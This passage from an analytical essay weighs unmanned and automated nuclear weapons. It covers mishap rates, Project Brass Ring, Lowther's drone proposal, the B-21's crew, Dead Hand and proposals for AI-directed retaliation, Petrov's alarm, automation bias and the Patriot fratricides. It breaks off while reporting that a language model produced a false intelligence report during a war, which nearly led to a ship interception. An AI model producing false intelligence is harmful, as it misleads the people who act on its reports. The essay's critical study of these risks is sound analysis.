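Such figures can change quickly, as they did in 2026. Air Force data up to late May gave the lowest accident rate of the decade (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*, 2026). On 15 June a B-52 on a test flight crashed shortly after take-off from Edwards Air Force Base in California, killing all eight people aboard (Romine, Winkie and colleagues, *8 crew members killed in B-52 bomber crash*, 2026). It had turned sharply right and then fallen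 at nearly a mile a minute (Associated Press, *B-52 on test flight plunged at nearly a mile a minute*, 2026).

Several differences between the aircraft make their rates hard to compare:

- A Reaper has one engine and a B-52 has eight, so an engine failure that destroys the first may be a minor problem for the second. An unmanned bomber would probably have more than one engine.
- The Air Force takes fewer precautions with drones. Its rules require a test flight after an engine change for most crewed aircraft but not for the MQ-9, as Task & Purpose reports. The Air Force would presumably maintain an unmanned nuclear bomber much more carefully.
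- Damage of $2.5 million is a modest repair on a B-2 and a large part of the value of a Reaper. A bomber can therefore have a Class A mishap and land safely, whereas by the magazine's count nearly two thirds of the Reaper's mishaps destroyed the aircraft.
- Mishap rates leave out aircraft that an enemy shoots down. The Congressional Research Service counted 28 Reapers among at least 42 American aircraft lost in the 2026 war with Iran, according to The Washington Times (2026). Commanders send drones where they would hesitate to send pilots, so this number reflects their choices as well as the aircraft's weaknesses.

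### Four aircraft in the air all year

Suppose a country kept four armed bombers in the air at all times. With 8,760 hours in a year, the patrol would fly 4 × 8,760 = 35,040 hours annually. At one serious mishap per 100,000 hours, it would have 0.35 serious mishaps a year, or about one every three years. The table repeats the calculation with the rates above.

| Rate | Serious mishaps per 100,000 hours | Average time between mishaps on the patrol |
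|---|---|---|
| Round number | 1 | 2.9 years |
| All crewed Air Force aircraft, 2023 | 1.18 | 2.4 years |
| B-52, whole service life | About 1.3 | 2.2 years |
| MQ-9, 2015–2021 (rough estimate) | 1.8 to 2.4 | 14 to 19 months |
| All unmanned Air Force aircraft, 2023 | 2.91 | 12 months |
| RQ-4, up to 2012 | About 15 | 10 weeks |

At the 2023 rates, the unmanned patrol would have about two and a half times as many serious mishaps as the crewed one. But even the crewed patrol would have about four over ten years, and each could involve several nuclear weapons. Most of this danger comes from keeping armed aircraft in the air at all. The United States did this with crewed bombers in the 1960s and stopped after the Thule crash. Unmanned bombers could make such patrols attractive again, because a crash would kill no crew.

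### From a lost aircraft to a lost weapon

A crash is still very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion. In 1968 the Defense Department set a standard requiring the chance of one to be below one in a million per weapon in an accident such as a crash or fire. If the unmanned patrol had one such accident a year with a single weapon aboard, and the weapon only just met the standard, an accidental nuclear explosion would happen about once in a million years. With a crew aboard, the lower mishap rate would reduce that to about once in 2.4 million years.

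These figures assume that the bombs meet the standard, which nobody can verify directly because the test would require crashing a million of them. Still, the design of the weapon matters far more than the presence of a crew. A bomb like those at Goldsboro, with only one switch to prevent a nuclear explosion in a crash, would be dangerous on either kind of aircraft. Engineers have since isolated the firing circuits from stray electricity. The weapons on American bombers now also contain conventional explosives that are much harder to set off by accident, which makes another Palomares or Thule less likely.

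Crews may have a larger effect on who ends up with a weapon after a failure. The RQ-170 came down in an adversary's territory and the S-70 in an enemy's, while the bombers of the 1960s crashed in the United States or in allied countries. Much of that difference comes from where the aircraft were flying. An adversary can also get hold of a crewed aircraft. In April 2001, an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on Hainan. Its crew had time to destroy some, but not all, of the secret equipment aboard.

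If a damaged bomber stayed in the air for a few minutes, its crew could choose where to come down and disable the weapons. Remote operators could not do this if they had lost their link to the aircraft. The commander at Yuba City steered his bomber away from people, but at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule the aircraft broke up or burned before the crew could do anything similar.

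## Proposals for unmanned nuclear bombers and the arguments for them

The U.S. Air Force began its first attempt at an unmanned nuclear bomber in 1949 because it doubted that a crew could drop a hydrogen bomb and survive. Later supporters argued that such an aircraft would be cheaper than a crewed bomber or could stay in the air longer. A related argument is that automation would make a country's nuclear threats more believable.

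### Project Brass Ring

Nobody had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1949, so the Air Force had to plan for one from rough guesses about its size and effects. Its planners expected an explosion that would char wood 20 miles away, according to an internal history that the journalist Adam Rawnsley describes in *America Almost Had a Nuclear-Armed Drone Bomber ... in the 1950s*. Within two and a half years, they wanted an aircraft or missile that could carry a 10,000-pound bomb 4,000 nautical miles (about 7,400 km) and set it off within two miles of the target. They did not believe engineers could build such a missile in time, so they decided to convert the B-47, a fairly cheap and readily available jet bomber, into a drone. They called the effort Project Brass Ring.

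The United States had already tried flying large aircraft by radio during the Second World War. American crews took off in old bombers full of explosives and were supposed to bail out, leaving controllers in a second aircraft to crash the bomber into its target. On 12 August 1944, one of these bombers exploded too early and killed both men aboard, including Joseph Kennedy Jr., the elder brother of the future president. By July 1946 the technique had improved. Geographical Imaginations' *Drones and atomic bombs* describes how operators at the Bikini nuclear tests launched four B-17s with nobody aboard, flew them through the mushroom cloud and landed them. The first entered the cloud eight minutes after the explosion. But the controllers always stayed within about eight miles of the aircraft.

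The engineers on Brass Ring considered three ways of covering a much greater distance. The B-47 could fly automatically under the control of a ground station. A crew could take off, set the course and bail out over friendly territory. Or a second, crewed B-47 could follow the first and steer it by radio. At the target, the aircraft would either dive and explode with its bomb or drop the bomb and destroy itself later. It would not come back in either case, which made it more like a large cruise missile than a bomber that could patrol and return.

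Navigation was the hardest problem for an aircraft flying alone. Over 4,000 nautical miles, a constant heading error of about three hundredths of a degree would put it two miles off target. Steering from a second aircraft avoided this problem, but an enemy could jam the radio signal. The engineers hoped a directional antenna would help. Boeing and Sperry, the two main contractors, quarreled and withheld information from each other. In June 1951, the Los Alamos laboratory warned the Air Force to expect a bomb of 50,000 pounds. A B-47 could carry that weight far enough only by flying lower and refueling on the way. A converted B-47 and its control aircraft made several successful test flights in the spring of 1952, but the forecast cost more than doubled that year, to $10.3 million.

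The Air Force canceled Brass Ring in the spring of 1953. By then it no longer needed an unmanned bomber, because nuclear weapons were getting smaller and tests in late 1952 had convinced scientists that a bomb falling under a parachute would give a crew time to escape. Popular Science, though, attributes the cancellation largely to the limits of remote piloting at the time. Colonel T. S. Jeffrey, who directed the Air Force's strategic combat systems, did call Brass Ring an "operationally unfeasible, undependable and unproven method of delivery".

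### Adam Lowther's nuclear drone

Adam Lowther made the fullest public case for an unmanned nuclear bomber in his 2009 article in Armed Forces Journal. The American bomber fleet was 90% smaller than in 1959, and only the 20 B-2s could get through modern air defenses. Lowther expected a new crewed bomber to cost more than $1 billion per aircraft, which Congress might refuse to pay. He proposed a stealthy drone that would cost $150 million, carry two B61 nuclear bombs and be used only for the nuclear mission. Its designers could start from the X-47B, an experimental drone that Northrop Grumman was building for the Navy. The Pentagon had already put about $1.4 billion into that aircraft and an earlier program, so Lowther thought the new drone could be ready long before 2018.

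If he was right, the United States could have replaced a few expensive bombers with many cheap unmanned ones. These could scatter across small airfields in a crisis, wait near mobile targets, turn back if the president changed his mind, and fly through radiation that would kill a pilot. Some of these advantages are real, but few require removing the pilot.

Lowther arrived at $1 billion by assuming that the new bomber would cost half as much as the B-2, which had cost $44 billion for 21 aircraft. He did not explain his $150 million figure for the drone. He also left out how much each aircraft can carry. With two bombs aboard, his drone would cost $75 million per bomb. A $1 billion bomber carrying 16 bombs, as a B-2 can, would cost $62.5 million per bomb. The Air Force later set a target price for the B-21 of about $550 million in 2010 dollars. At that price, a bomber carrying eight bombs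 would be cheaper per bomb than the drone, but the Air Force has not said how many the B-21 can carry.

The number of aircraft matters as well as the cost per bomb. Because $1 billion would buy six drones, an enemy planning a surprise attack would have to destroy six aircraft at up to six airfields instead of one aircraft at one. Lowther's drone would be less than half the size of a B-52 and need a much shorter runway, so it could use more airfields. This is his best argument, because bombers' vulnerability on the ground creates much of the pressure to launch them early.

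Lowther did not account for everything dispersal would require. Each airfield would need guards, certified weapons handlers and a secure connection to the operators. The drone would also have to be based fairly close to its target. Northrop Grumman gave the X-47B's range as just over 2,100 nautical miles (about 3,900 km), while a B-52 can fly about 14,160 km. Without tankers, a drone based on the X-47B could not reach a target 8,000 km away. The United States would have to base it in allied countries, where the host government would have a say and the drone would be closer to the enemy's missiles.

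A pilot also takes up little of the space in a bomber. The F-35A has a pilot aboard, yet it is stealthy, carries two B61-12 bombs internally, uses ordinary fighter runways and costs well under $150 million. It cannot fly as far as the X-47B, partly because the X-47B carries fuel in the space a cockpit would take up. The other advantages of Lowther's drone, its low cost and ease of dispersal, would come mainly from its small size.

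Lowther also wanted the drone to change course if its target moved, or to circle if operators lost track of the target. Crewed bombers can do both. Circling would use up the drone's limited range. If it took off 1,000 km from its target and had to return to the same base, it would have about 1,900 km of flying left for circling, or two and a quarter hours at 850 km/h. During that time it would be inside enemy air defenses with live weapons. Operators would have to identify the target over a link that might fail or reveal the aircraft's position, or leave this to software, in which case a machine would be choosing where to use a nuclear weapon.

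Mobile missile launchers are the most important moving targets in a nuclear war. A government that expected drones to hunt its launchers would have a reason to fire the missiles before the drones found them. Better aircraft for this mission, whether crewed or uncrewed, could therefore make a crisis more dangerous.

The ability to recall a drone before it releases its weapons is an advantage over missiles, to which Lowther compared it, but not over the bombers he proposed replacing, because commanders can already call back their crews.

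The radiation argument has a better basis, since the drones at Bikini did fly through a mushroom cloud. However, the Air Force later used crewed aircraft to collect samples from such clouds. A bomber flying at 850 km/h would cross a cloud 20 km wide in less than a minute and a half, and its crew could often fly around it. A nuclear explosion can also damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse and disrupt radio signals. An unmanned bomber would depend more on electronics and radio than a crewed one, so without protection against the pulse it might survive the radiation and still be useless. In 2010, the Air Force did not plan to include that protection in the first version of its next bomber, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

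Lowther acknowledged critics' fear that a crash could put a nuclear weapon in terrorists' hands. He answered that the planned Reliable Replacement Warhead could address some of these concerns, but Congress had already stopped funding it. He also acknowledged that many aviators saw more accountability and moral certainty in a crewed bomber. He judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, but he did not explain how operators would keep control if the link failed.

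He was more accurate about the flying. The X-47B landed on an aircraft carrier in 2013 and took fuel from a tanker in 2015. The Navy then decided to build an unmanned tanker and left strike missions to crewed aircraft.

### Longer flights than a crew can make

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Manned, Unmanned on the Merits*, retired Lieutenant General Christopher Miller, who had been in charge of the Air Force's strategic plans, argued that the compelling case for removing the pilot would be something the aircraft could not do with people aboard, such as supporting troops for longer than a crew could endure. He did not consider sparing crews from danger a sufficient reason, because they had always accepted that danger.

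A long nuclear patrol might meet that test. Supporters can point to an unmanned aircraft that flew for 80 hours, about twice as long as the longest B-2 missions. A government that feared a surprise attack could use such endurance to keep weapons in the air, out of the attacker's reach. Operators on the ground could change shifts during the flight. Keeping one bomber in the air for 30 days would take 18 flights of 40 hours, or nine of 80 hours.

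| Flight | People aboard | Time in the air | Source of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-47, 1959 | Yes | 80 hours 36 minutes | Refueling in the air |
| B-2 to Afghanistan, 2001 | Yes | About 44 hours | Refueling in the air |
| B-2 to Iran, 2025 | Yes | About 37 hours | Refueling in the air |
| Orion drone, 2014 | No | 80 hours | One load of fuel |
| Zephyr drone, 2025 | No | 67 days | Sunlight |

The two unmanned records come from aircraft that could not replace a bomber. Orion was a slow propeller aircraft, and Zephyr is so light that it can carry only a few kilograms. A jet with heavy weapons would have to refuel to fly that long. At 850 km/h, a B-52 runs out of fuel in under 17 hours, so it would need at least four refuelings to stay up for 80 hours. An unmanned bomber with the same fuel consumption would need as many, and each would require a tanker, which today has a crew. Refueling is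 also dangerous, as the collision over Palomares showed.

Crewed aircraft have also stayed in the air for long periods. The B-47 of 1959 flew for longer than Orion did 55 years later. In 1958 and 1959, two men kept a small Cessna flying over the American Southwest for almost 65 days, taking fuel from a truck driving beneath them. Neither flight proves that a crew could authenticate an order and attack competently at the end. A crewed patrol can last only as long as people can stay alert, which depends on sleep and the number of people aboard. A B-2 has a cot so that one pilot can rest while the other flies.

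An unmanned bomber would therefore have an advantage on patrols of several days if it had tankers and a reliable engine. A nuclear force probably does not need such patrols, because another crewed bomber can take over when a crew tires, though this requires more flights. SAC kept its airborne alert going for years this way.

### Why officials wanted a pilot

When the Air Force was planning its next bomber, American officials publicly discussed whether it should be manned. General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force chief of staff, had no doubt that the aircraft should be able to carry nuclear weapons, "and that means it probably should be manned", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, was less certain that it needed a crew.

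Lieutenant General David Deptula objected to unmanned nuclear missions in February 2010, even though the Air Force intelligence and surveillance work he oversaw relied heavily on drones. "Sure, we could do it. Why would you?" he said, according to Government Executive's *General warns of unmanned aircraft 'infatuation'* (2010). He compared the state of unmanned aviation to that of crewed aircraft in 1918 or 1920. The comparison implied that drones would improve greatly, but Deptula wanted supporters to show what the country would gain from using them for nuclear missions, and better technology alone does not show that.

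*The Obama Bomber*, a January 2010 editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, argued that the Pentagon would find it "virtually impossible" to put nuclear weapons on the bomber without someone in the cockpit, because the danger of a mishap would be too great. The editorial also pointed to the remote pilot's vulnerable link to the aircraft and poorer view of what was happening around it. It expected that fully autonomous aircraft might eventually solve these two problems, but they would not give anyone physical custody of the weapons.

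The Air Force was enthusiastic about drones for missions other than nuclear strike. In its *RPA Vector*, a plan for remotely piloted aircraft from 2013 to 2038, it called for new types that could operate in defended airspace. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Victory Through Vectory*, it foresaw drones that would refuel other aircraft, attack air defenses, jam radars, carry cargo and rescue wounded troops. Its planners were more cautious about nuclear strike, which they thought might need safeguards that did not yet exist.

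A senior defense official later told Popular Science that he did not expect to see drones in the contested airspace where a nuclear bomber might fly. He added that jamming could make an unarmed Global Hawk useless without anyone firing a shot. The magazine's writer commented that losing a Global Hawk would deprive a commander of some intelligence, but losing a nuclear bomber would be far worse. In 2016, General Robin Rand also preferred "the man in the loop", partly because of the B-21's nuclear mission.

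General Cartwright, who saw no need for a person aboard, was the main exception among senior officers. The agreement among the others is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them were briefly answering a question from the press or an audience, and few explained what a crew could do that a good ground station could not. Pilots have also long dominated the Air Force's leadership and might be expected to value pilots. But these officers supported drones for many other dangerous missions, so loyalty to pilots does not by itself explain why they treated nuclear weapons differently.

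### The B-21's crew

The defense secretary directed the Air Force to develop the B-21 as a bomber "capable of manned and unmanned operations", according to a letter included with a 2015 Pentagon audit. The War Zone's *Document Confirms B-21 To Be Delivered Optionally Manned And Nuclear Capable* describes a heavily censored copy of the audit that journalists obtained. The auditors wrote that the first version had to include all the hardware and software for carrying and releasing the B61-12 nuclear bomb, and that Congress wanted the aircraft certified for nuclear use within two years of entering service.

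Nothing in the published passages required the B-21 to carry nuclear weapons without a crew. An unmanned B-21 could gather intelligence, relay signals, drop conventional bombs or move between bases, while a crew flew every nuclear mission. Unmanned flights would leave the Air Force with no crew to rescue if the aircraft were shot down deep inside enemy territory, but they would also send an expensive aircraft full of secret technology into danger with nobody aboard. The War Zone's *Single Pilot B-21 Raider Operations Hint At Advanced AI Capabilities*, from November 2025, described fully unmanned flights as still "very aspirational".

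By then, the Air Force was considering a smaller change. In August 2025, General Thomas Bussiere, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, recommended that the B-21 have a crew of one pilot and one weapon systems officer, who operates sensors and weapons. He argued that the aircraft would demand skills well beyond flying, including electronic warfare and managing a battle. Two pilots would make long flights safer, though the Air Force could have trained the weapons officer to land the aircraft in an emergency.

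His successor, General Stephen Davis, said in January 2026 that the discussion was still open. He recalled that the Air Force had had the same debate over the B-2 and had chosen two pilots partly because it was buying so few of such an expensive aircraft. *USAF Decides Against Flying B-21 Raiders With Just One Pilot* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that in July the Air Force chose two pilots for the B-21 as well. The Air Force will train some weapons officers as pilots to keep their experience.

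The U.S. Air Force briefly explained its decision in *Air force announces B-21 Raider crew complement*, writing that a two-pilot crew "optimally supports the aircraft's mission profile". It also mentioned long missions in heavily defended areas, but not nuclear control. Both options would have put two people in the cockpit, so the decision doesn't show what the Air Force thinks of unmanned bombers. It does show that the service wanted more piloting ability aboard its most automated bomber, even after years of progress in software that can fly an aircraft.

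The Air Force has not publicly ruled out flying the B-21 without a crew. Trevithick notes that the aircraft's automation might someday allow it, and that it is unclear whether the service might return to the idea of a single pilot. If the B-21 does fly unmanned, it will probably do so first on missions without nuclear weapons. Those flights would produce accident and lost-link records, which do not yet exist for this kind of aircraft, and would make unmanned nuclear missions seem like a smaller step.

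### Russia, China and North Korea

Russia has come closest to announcing an unmanned nuclear bomber. In 2012, Lieutenant General Zhikharev spoke of a "pilotless" aircraft that might arrive after 2040. In 2016, *Pravda* cited unnamed officials in describing a hypersonic bomber with an unmanned version. Neither statement has led to any publicly known aircraft, and Russia's nuclear bombers in service, the Tu-95MS and the Tu-160, have crews. The statements are evidence that some Russian officers found the idea attractive, but not that Russia is building such a bomber.

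There is much better evidence for Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo. President Putin said in October 2025 that Russia had tested it under the power of its own reactor. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones among the weapons Russia was developing. North Korea said in 2023 that it had tested Haeil, an underwater drone intended to carry a nuclear warhead. Outsiders have not confirmed what either weapon can do. Both are one-way weapons, so they show that the two governments will trust a machine to carry a warhead to a target, but not that either would send live weapons on patrol without people and expect them back.

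China's known nuclear bomber, the H-6N, has a crew. Satellite photographs from 2025 show very large flying-wing drones at a Chinese test base, one about as wide as a B-2. Their shape and size have led to speculation that they are bombers, but they are at least as likely to be for reconnaissance, and nothing public connects them with nuclear weapons. Any of these countries could have a secret program. A drone built for conventional bombing would be hard to distinguish from a nuclear one. American intelligence had the same difficulty with Soviet bombers in 1956.

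### Making retaliation automatic

Supporters of automation also argue that it can make nuclear threats more believable. If a government threatens to use nuclear weapons against a country that can retaliate, its opponent may reason that no sane leader would carry out such a suicidal threat. The threat becomes more believable if the leader has given up the power to stop the attack.

The economist Thomas Schelling compared such contests to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A computer that launches nuclear weapons under set conditions would have the same effect, because the prospect of disaster would not stop it from launching. The tactic fails if both drivers use it, or if the other driver does not see it happen.

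Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", had a more defensive purpose, which was to ensure retaliation was possible even if an American attack had killed the country's leaders. Its sensors measured radiation, ground tremors and air pressure. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that the Soviet Union put it into use and think it may still be active in some form, but it passed the launch decision to an officer in a bunker rather than launching by itself. An attacker who knew about Perimeter could not expect to escape retaliation by killing the leadership. But the Soviet government kept it secret, so it could not deter anyone.

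In 2019, ten years after his article on drones, Lowther argued with Curtis McGiffin of the Air Force Institute of Technology that the United States might need its own version. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI system, with responses chosen in advance, that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces" (quoted in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019). They have since repeated the proposal.

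The problem they describe is real, but there are other ways to deal with it. Missile submarines at sea can survive a surprise attack and retaliate later, so a president does not have to decide within minutes. A president can also authorize other people to give the order under defined conditions, in case an attack kills everyone who could otherwise give it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) reports that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did so in various circumstances. Delegation carries its own risk of unauthorized use, but a person still judges whether an attack has really happened.

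Such judgments are difficult to automate. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its results contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. VRYAN only advised people, but a system that could also launch weapons would have acted on the same biased estimates.

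### A survey experiment on automated threats

Michael Horowitz, a coauthor of the 2019 study *A Stable Nuclear Future*, and fellow political scientist Joshua Schwartz tested whether automation makes a threat more effective (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026, *Delegating Destruction*). They asked members of the British public and Parliament to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario, Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

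One version left humans in control. In the other, Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. In the first survey, the researchers stated outright that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They left that sentence out of the later surveys to make the contrast less stark.

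| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one of the two versions | Each person read one of the two versions | Each member read both, in random order |
| Perceived chance of a Russian nuclear attack if NATO intervened | 12.3 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without: no significant difference |
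| Support for intervening | Lower with automation: 20% strongly opposed it, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 percentage points lower with automation |
| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | More than 13 percentage points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without: no significant difference |

Automation made the threat more believable to the public, but its effect on support for intervening was clear in only one of the two public surveys. Members of Parliament became less willing to intervene even though they did not think a nuclear attack was any more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, since nobody can bargain with a computer. Backing down may also have seemed easier to explain to voters. The experiment did not test either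 explanation. With 117 members in the sample, a difference of 9 percentage points amounts to ten or eleven people.

Most of the effect on the members came from the threat itself rather than its automation. They had first read a version in which Putin gave NATO only a vague warning. Schwartz and Horowitz measured opposition to intervening on a seven-point scale. Compared with the vague warning, an explicit nuclear threat under human control raised opposition by 0.39 points and an automated threat raised it by 0.56, so automation accounted for only about 30% of the 0.56-point increase.

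The scenario also made automation more convincing than it might be in a real crisis, because intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. A real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a secret way to stop the launch. People answering a survey also do not face the pressures of war, including the consequences of abandoning an ally.

The experiment tested automated launch, not unmanned bombers. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that governments may be tempted to automate nuclear weapons to intimidate others, and they state that their finding does not mean governments should. The public's greater fear of accidents shows why the temptation is dangerous, because an automated threat may work partly by making an unintended nuclear war seem more likely.

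The credibility argument gives little support to an unmanned bomber whose operators must send a release command. A leader would still have to decide to send it, and an opponent could still doubt that he would. Removing the crew might weaken the signal, since the government would risk an aircraft but no lives. To gain the credibility that Schelling's driver gains, the government would have to program the bomber to attack unless recalled. That is the opposite of positive control, because a broken radio would be enough to start a nuclear war.

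## How much a human in the loop can be relied on

The case for keeping people in control of nuclear weapons assumes that they would recognize a mistake and stop. That depends on what they can see, how much time they have and what they are trained to do. A bomber crew is badly placed to recognize a mistake because it can check that an order is valid but cannot see the warning data behind it or learn the president's reasons.

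### What a crew could refuse

The crew would have a few clues, such as how tense the past days had been and whether they could still reach their base by radio. An attack order in a quiet week would look absurd, and a crew might well question it. But a false warning is most likely to lead to an attack order during a real crisis, when everything the crew knows would make the order believable.

The duty to refuse illegal orders gives the crew little help. The *Manual for Courts-Martial* allows courts to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and anyone who disobeys such an order does so "at the peril of the subordinate". The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime, and obedience is no defense if a person of ordinary sense would have known that the order was unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is obviously illegal, but to judge an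 order to strike a target in a prepared plan, a crew would have to know what was there, what its destruction would achieve and how many civilians lived nearby.

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He was willing to launch and only wanted to know what check existed. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know. It took him out of training and later discharged him.

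If every crew investigated the reasons for an order before acting, an enemy could doubt that the weapons would ever be used. The Air Force therefore selects dependable people, screens them continually and drills them until the procedure is routine. People with serious doubts tend to leave or never apply. As a result, crews are unlikely either to attack without an order or to refuse a valid one.

No crew has received a real order to use nuclear weapons since 1945, so nobody knows how many would refuse. The psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments in the early 1960s offer indirect evidence. In one, 26 of 40 volunteers gave another person what they believed was the strongest electric shock because an experimenter in the room told them to. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth did so. When two other people, secretly working for Milgram, refused to continue,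 only 4 of 40 gave the strongest shock.

Milgram's volunteers had not spent years rehearsing the act, so the percentages who obeyed can't be applied to bomber crews. The differences between versions of the experiment are more useful, because they suggest that orders are easier to refuse when they come from far away or when someone else has already refused. Both findings may apply to a crew in the air, which gets its orders by radio and includes at least two people who must cooperate.

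Operators at a ground station would have a commander close by, who could also replace anyone who refused an order. A refusal there may cause only a few minutes' delay, whereas a refusal in a cockpit keeps that aircraft's weapons from being used. This gives a crew a real advantage for "never", though it somewhat weakens "always".

### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

The best-known case of a person overruling a nuclear warning took place in a bunker. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the shift at Serpukhov-15, a site south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable.

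Petrov's job was to assess the data and report to his superiors, who would have passed a serious warning on toward the country's leaders. He had no authority to launch anything. He telephoned his superiors and reported the alarm as false, though some retellings imply that he hid it.

He later gave several reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it. The specialists watching the satellites' images could see no missiles, and ground radar had not detected any, though missiles would have taken some minutes to come within its range. Even so, he put the odds of a real attack at about even. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

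Petrov was right that the warning was false, but it is less clear that he prevented a war. Russian officials have since said that a decision to retaliate would have required confirmation from other sources, including the radars. If so, passing the warning on as genuine might have caused nothing worse than a frightening quarter of an hour. But a confident report from the warning center would have reached Soviet leaders at a tense time, three weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, when they already feared a first strike.

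Petrov could see the raw data, knew the warning system's weaknesses and could talk to specialists in the same building. A bomber crew has almost none of these advantages. Petrov also had to decide whether the warning was true, while a crew has to decide only whether an order is authentic. His case supports having knowledgeable people at warning centers, who can do their work whether or not the bombers have crews.

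Petrov thought his technical education had helped, and that colleagues who were purely professional soldiers might have reported an attack. If he was right, the safeguard was his presence on that shift, and a government cannot rely on having someone like him on duty.

The history of false alarms also cannot show that people can tell false warnings from real ones, because every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false. An officer who dismissed them all without looking would have a perfect record. If a country had, hypothetically, one serious false alarm a year and one real attack every 1,000 years, that officer would be right about 1,000 times for each time he was wrong. For a country with missile submarines at sea, though, dismissing a real warning is less dangerous than believing a false one, because the country can still retaliate after an attack.

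The closest known case to a bomber crew deciding alone happened on a submarine. On 27 October 1962, American warships near Cuba dropped small explosive charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. B-59 carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer aboard, the exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo made ready. Orlov said that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer traveling on the submarine, helped calm the captain. Other accounts differ about what the captain ordered and how seriously he meant it.

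If Orlov's account is right, one person aboard B-59 stopped a nuclear attack that another was about to start. An unmanned vessel that could not fire without a command would never have come so close to attacking. People who want crews on bombers can cite the incident as a reason to require several people to agree before an attack, but it also shows the danger of fear in a crew that is cut off from outside contact.

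### Trusting the machine too much

Petrov distrusted his computer, but experiments suggest that many people would have believed it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, students kept a marker on target while watching several gauges. Half of them also had a computer aid, usually right, that told them when something needed attention.

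On six occasions the aid did not report an event that the gauges showed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of these events, and students with it to 59%. On other occasions the aid reported a false problem and recommended a response that the gauges contradicted. The students had learned that the gauges were always accurate, but they followed the aid about 65% of the time.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had already found errors like the students' among experienced airline pilots in a 1998 simulator study. The pilots missed about half the events that the automation failed to handle. When a false message reported an engine fire, pilots shut the engine down even though their other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered signs of a fire that had not been there.

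In a further experiment, published in 2000, Skitka's team found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss problems the computer did not report and to follow its bad advice. Two people are much less than twice as careful as one when they share a source of error, and here both trusted the same computer. Teaching participants about automation bias made them follow false advice less often, but they still missed problems the computer did not report.

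The experiments involved simple tasks with low stakes, so the percentages do not carry over to nuclear operations, though the direction of the effect probably does. The effect matters at the warning stage and for remote operators of a bomber, who would get all their information about the aircraft through software. A crew relies on computers too, but it can also look out of the window, hear an engine and smell smoke.

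Two Patriot missile units made fatal mistakes of this kind in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was not working. Some of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so its crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard.

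The crew were in the loop by the usual definition, because they could have held fire. The British inquiry found that their training had stressed reacting quickly to generic threats rather than to those specific to Iraq, and had taught them too little about recognizing false alarms. They approved the computer's classification without a good way to test it in the time available.

Ten days later, a Patriot unit shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, who cowrote *A Stable Nuclear Future*, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit's computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently to prepare for a later decision. But the battery was set to fire automatically, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. People could have prevented the shot, but the officer who gave the order did not understand that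 it would make the battery fire.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later concluded that Patriot operators had been trained to trust the system's software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which gave the software millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even an excellent system would probably have made some errors. The operators were there to catch them, but their training had prepared them for the opposite task of firing before a real missile hit them.

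Missile defense crews have to act quickly because a real missile would destroy their battery in seconds. The officers who control a bomber don't face that time pressure, and it would be a mistake to train them as if they did.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

The CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a recent case involving a language model. An intelligence report circulated in the U.S. military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military planned to intercept the ship.

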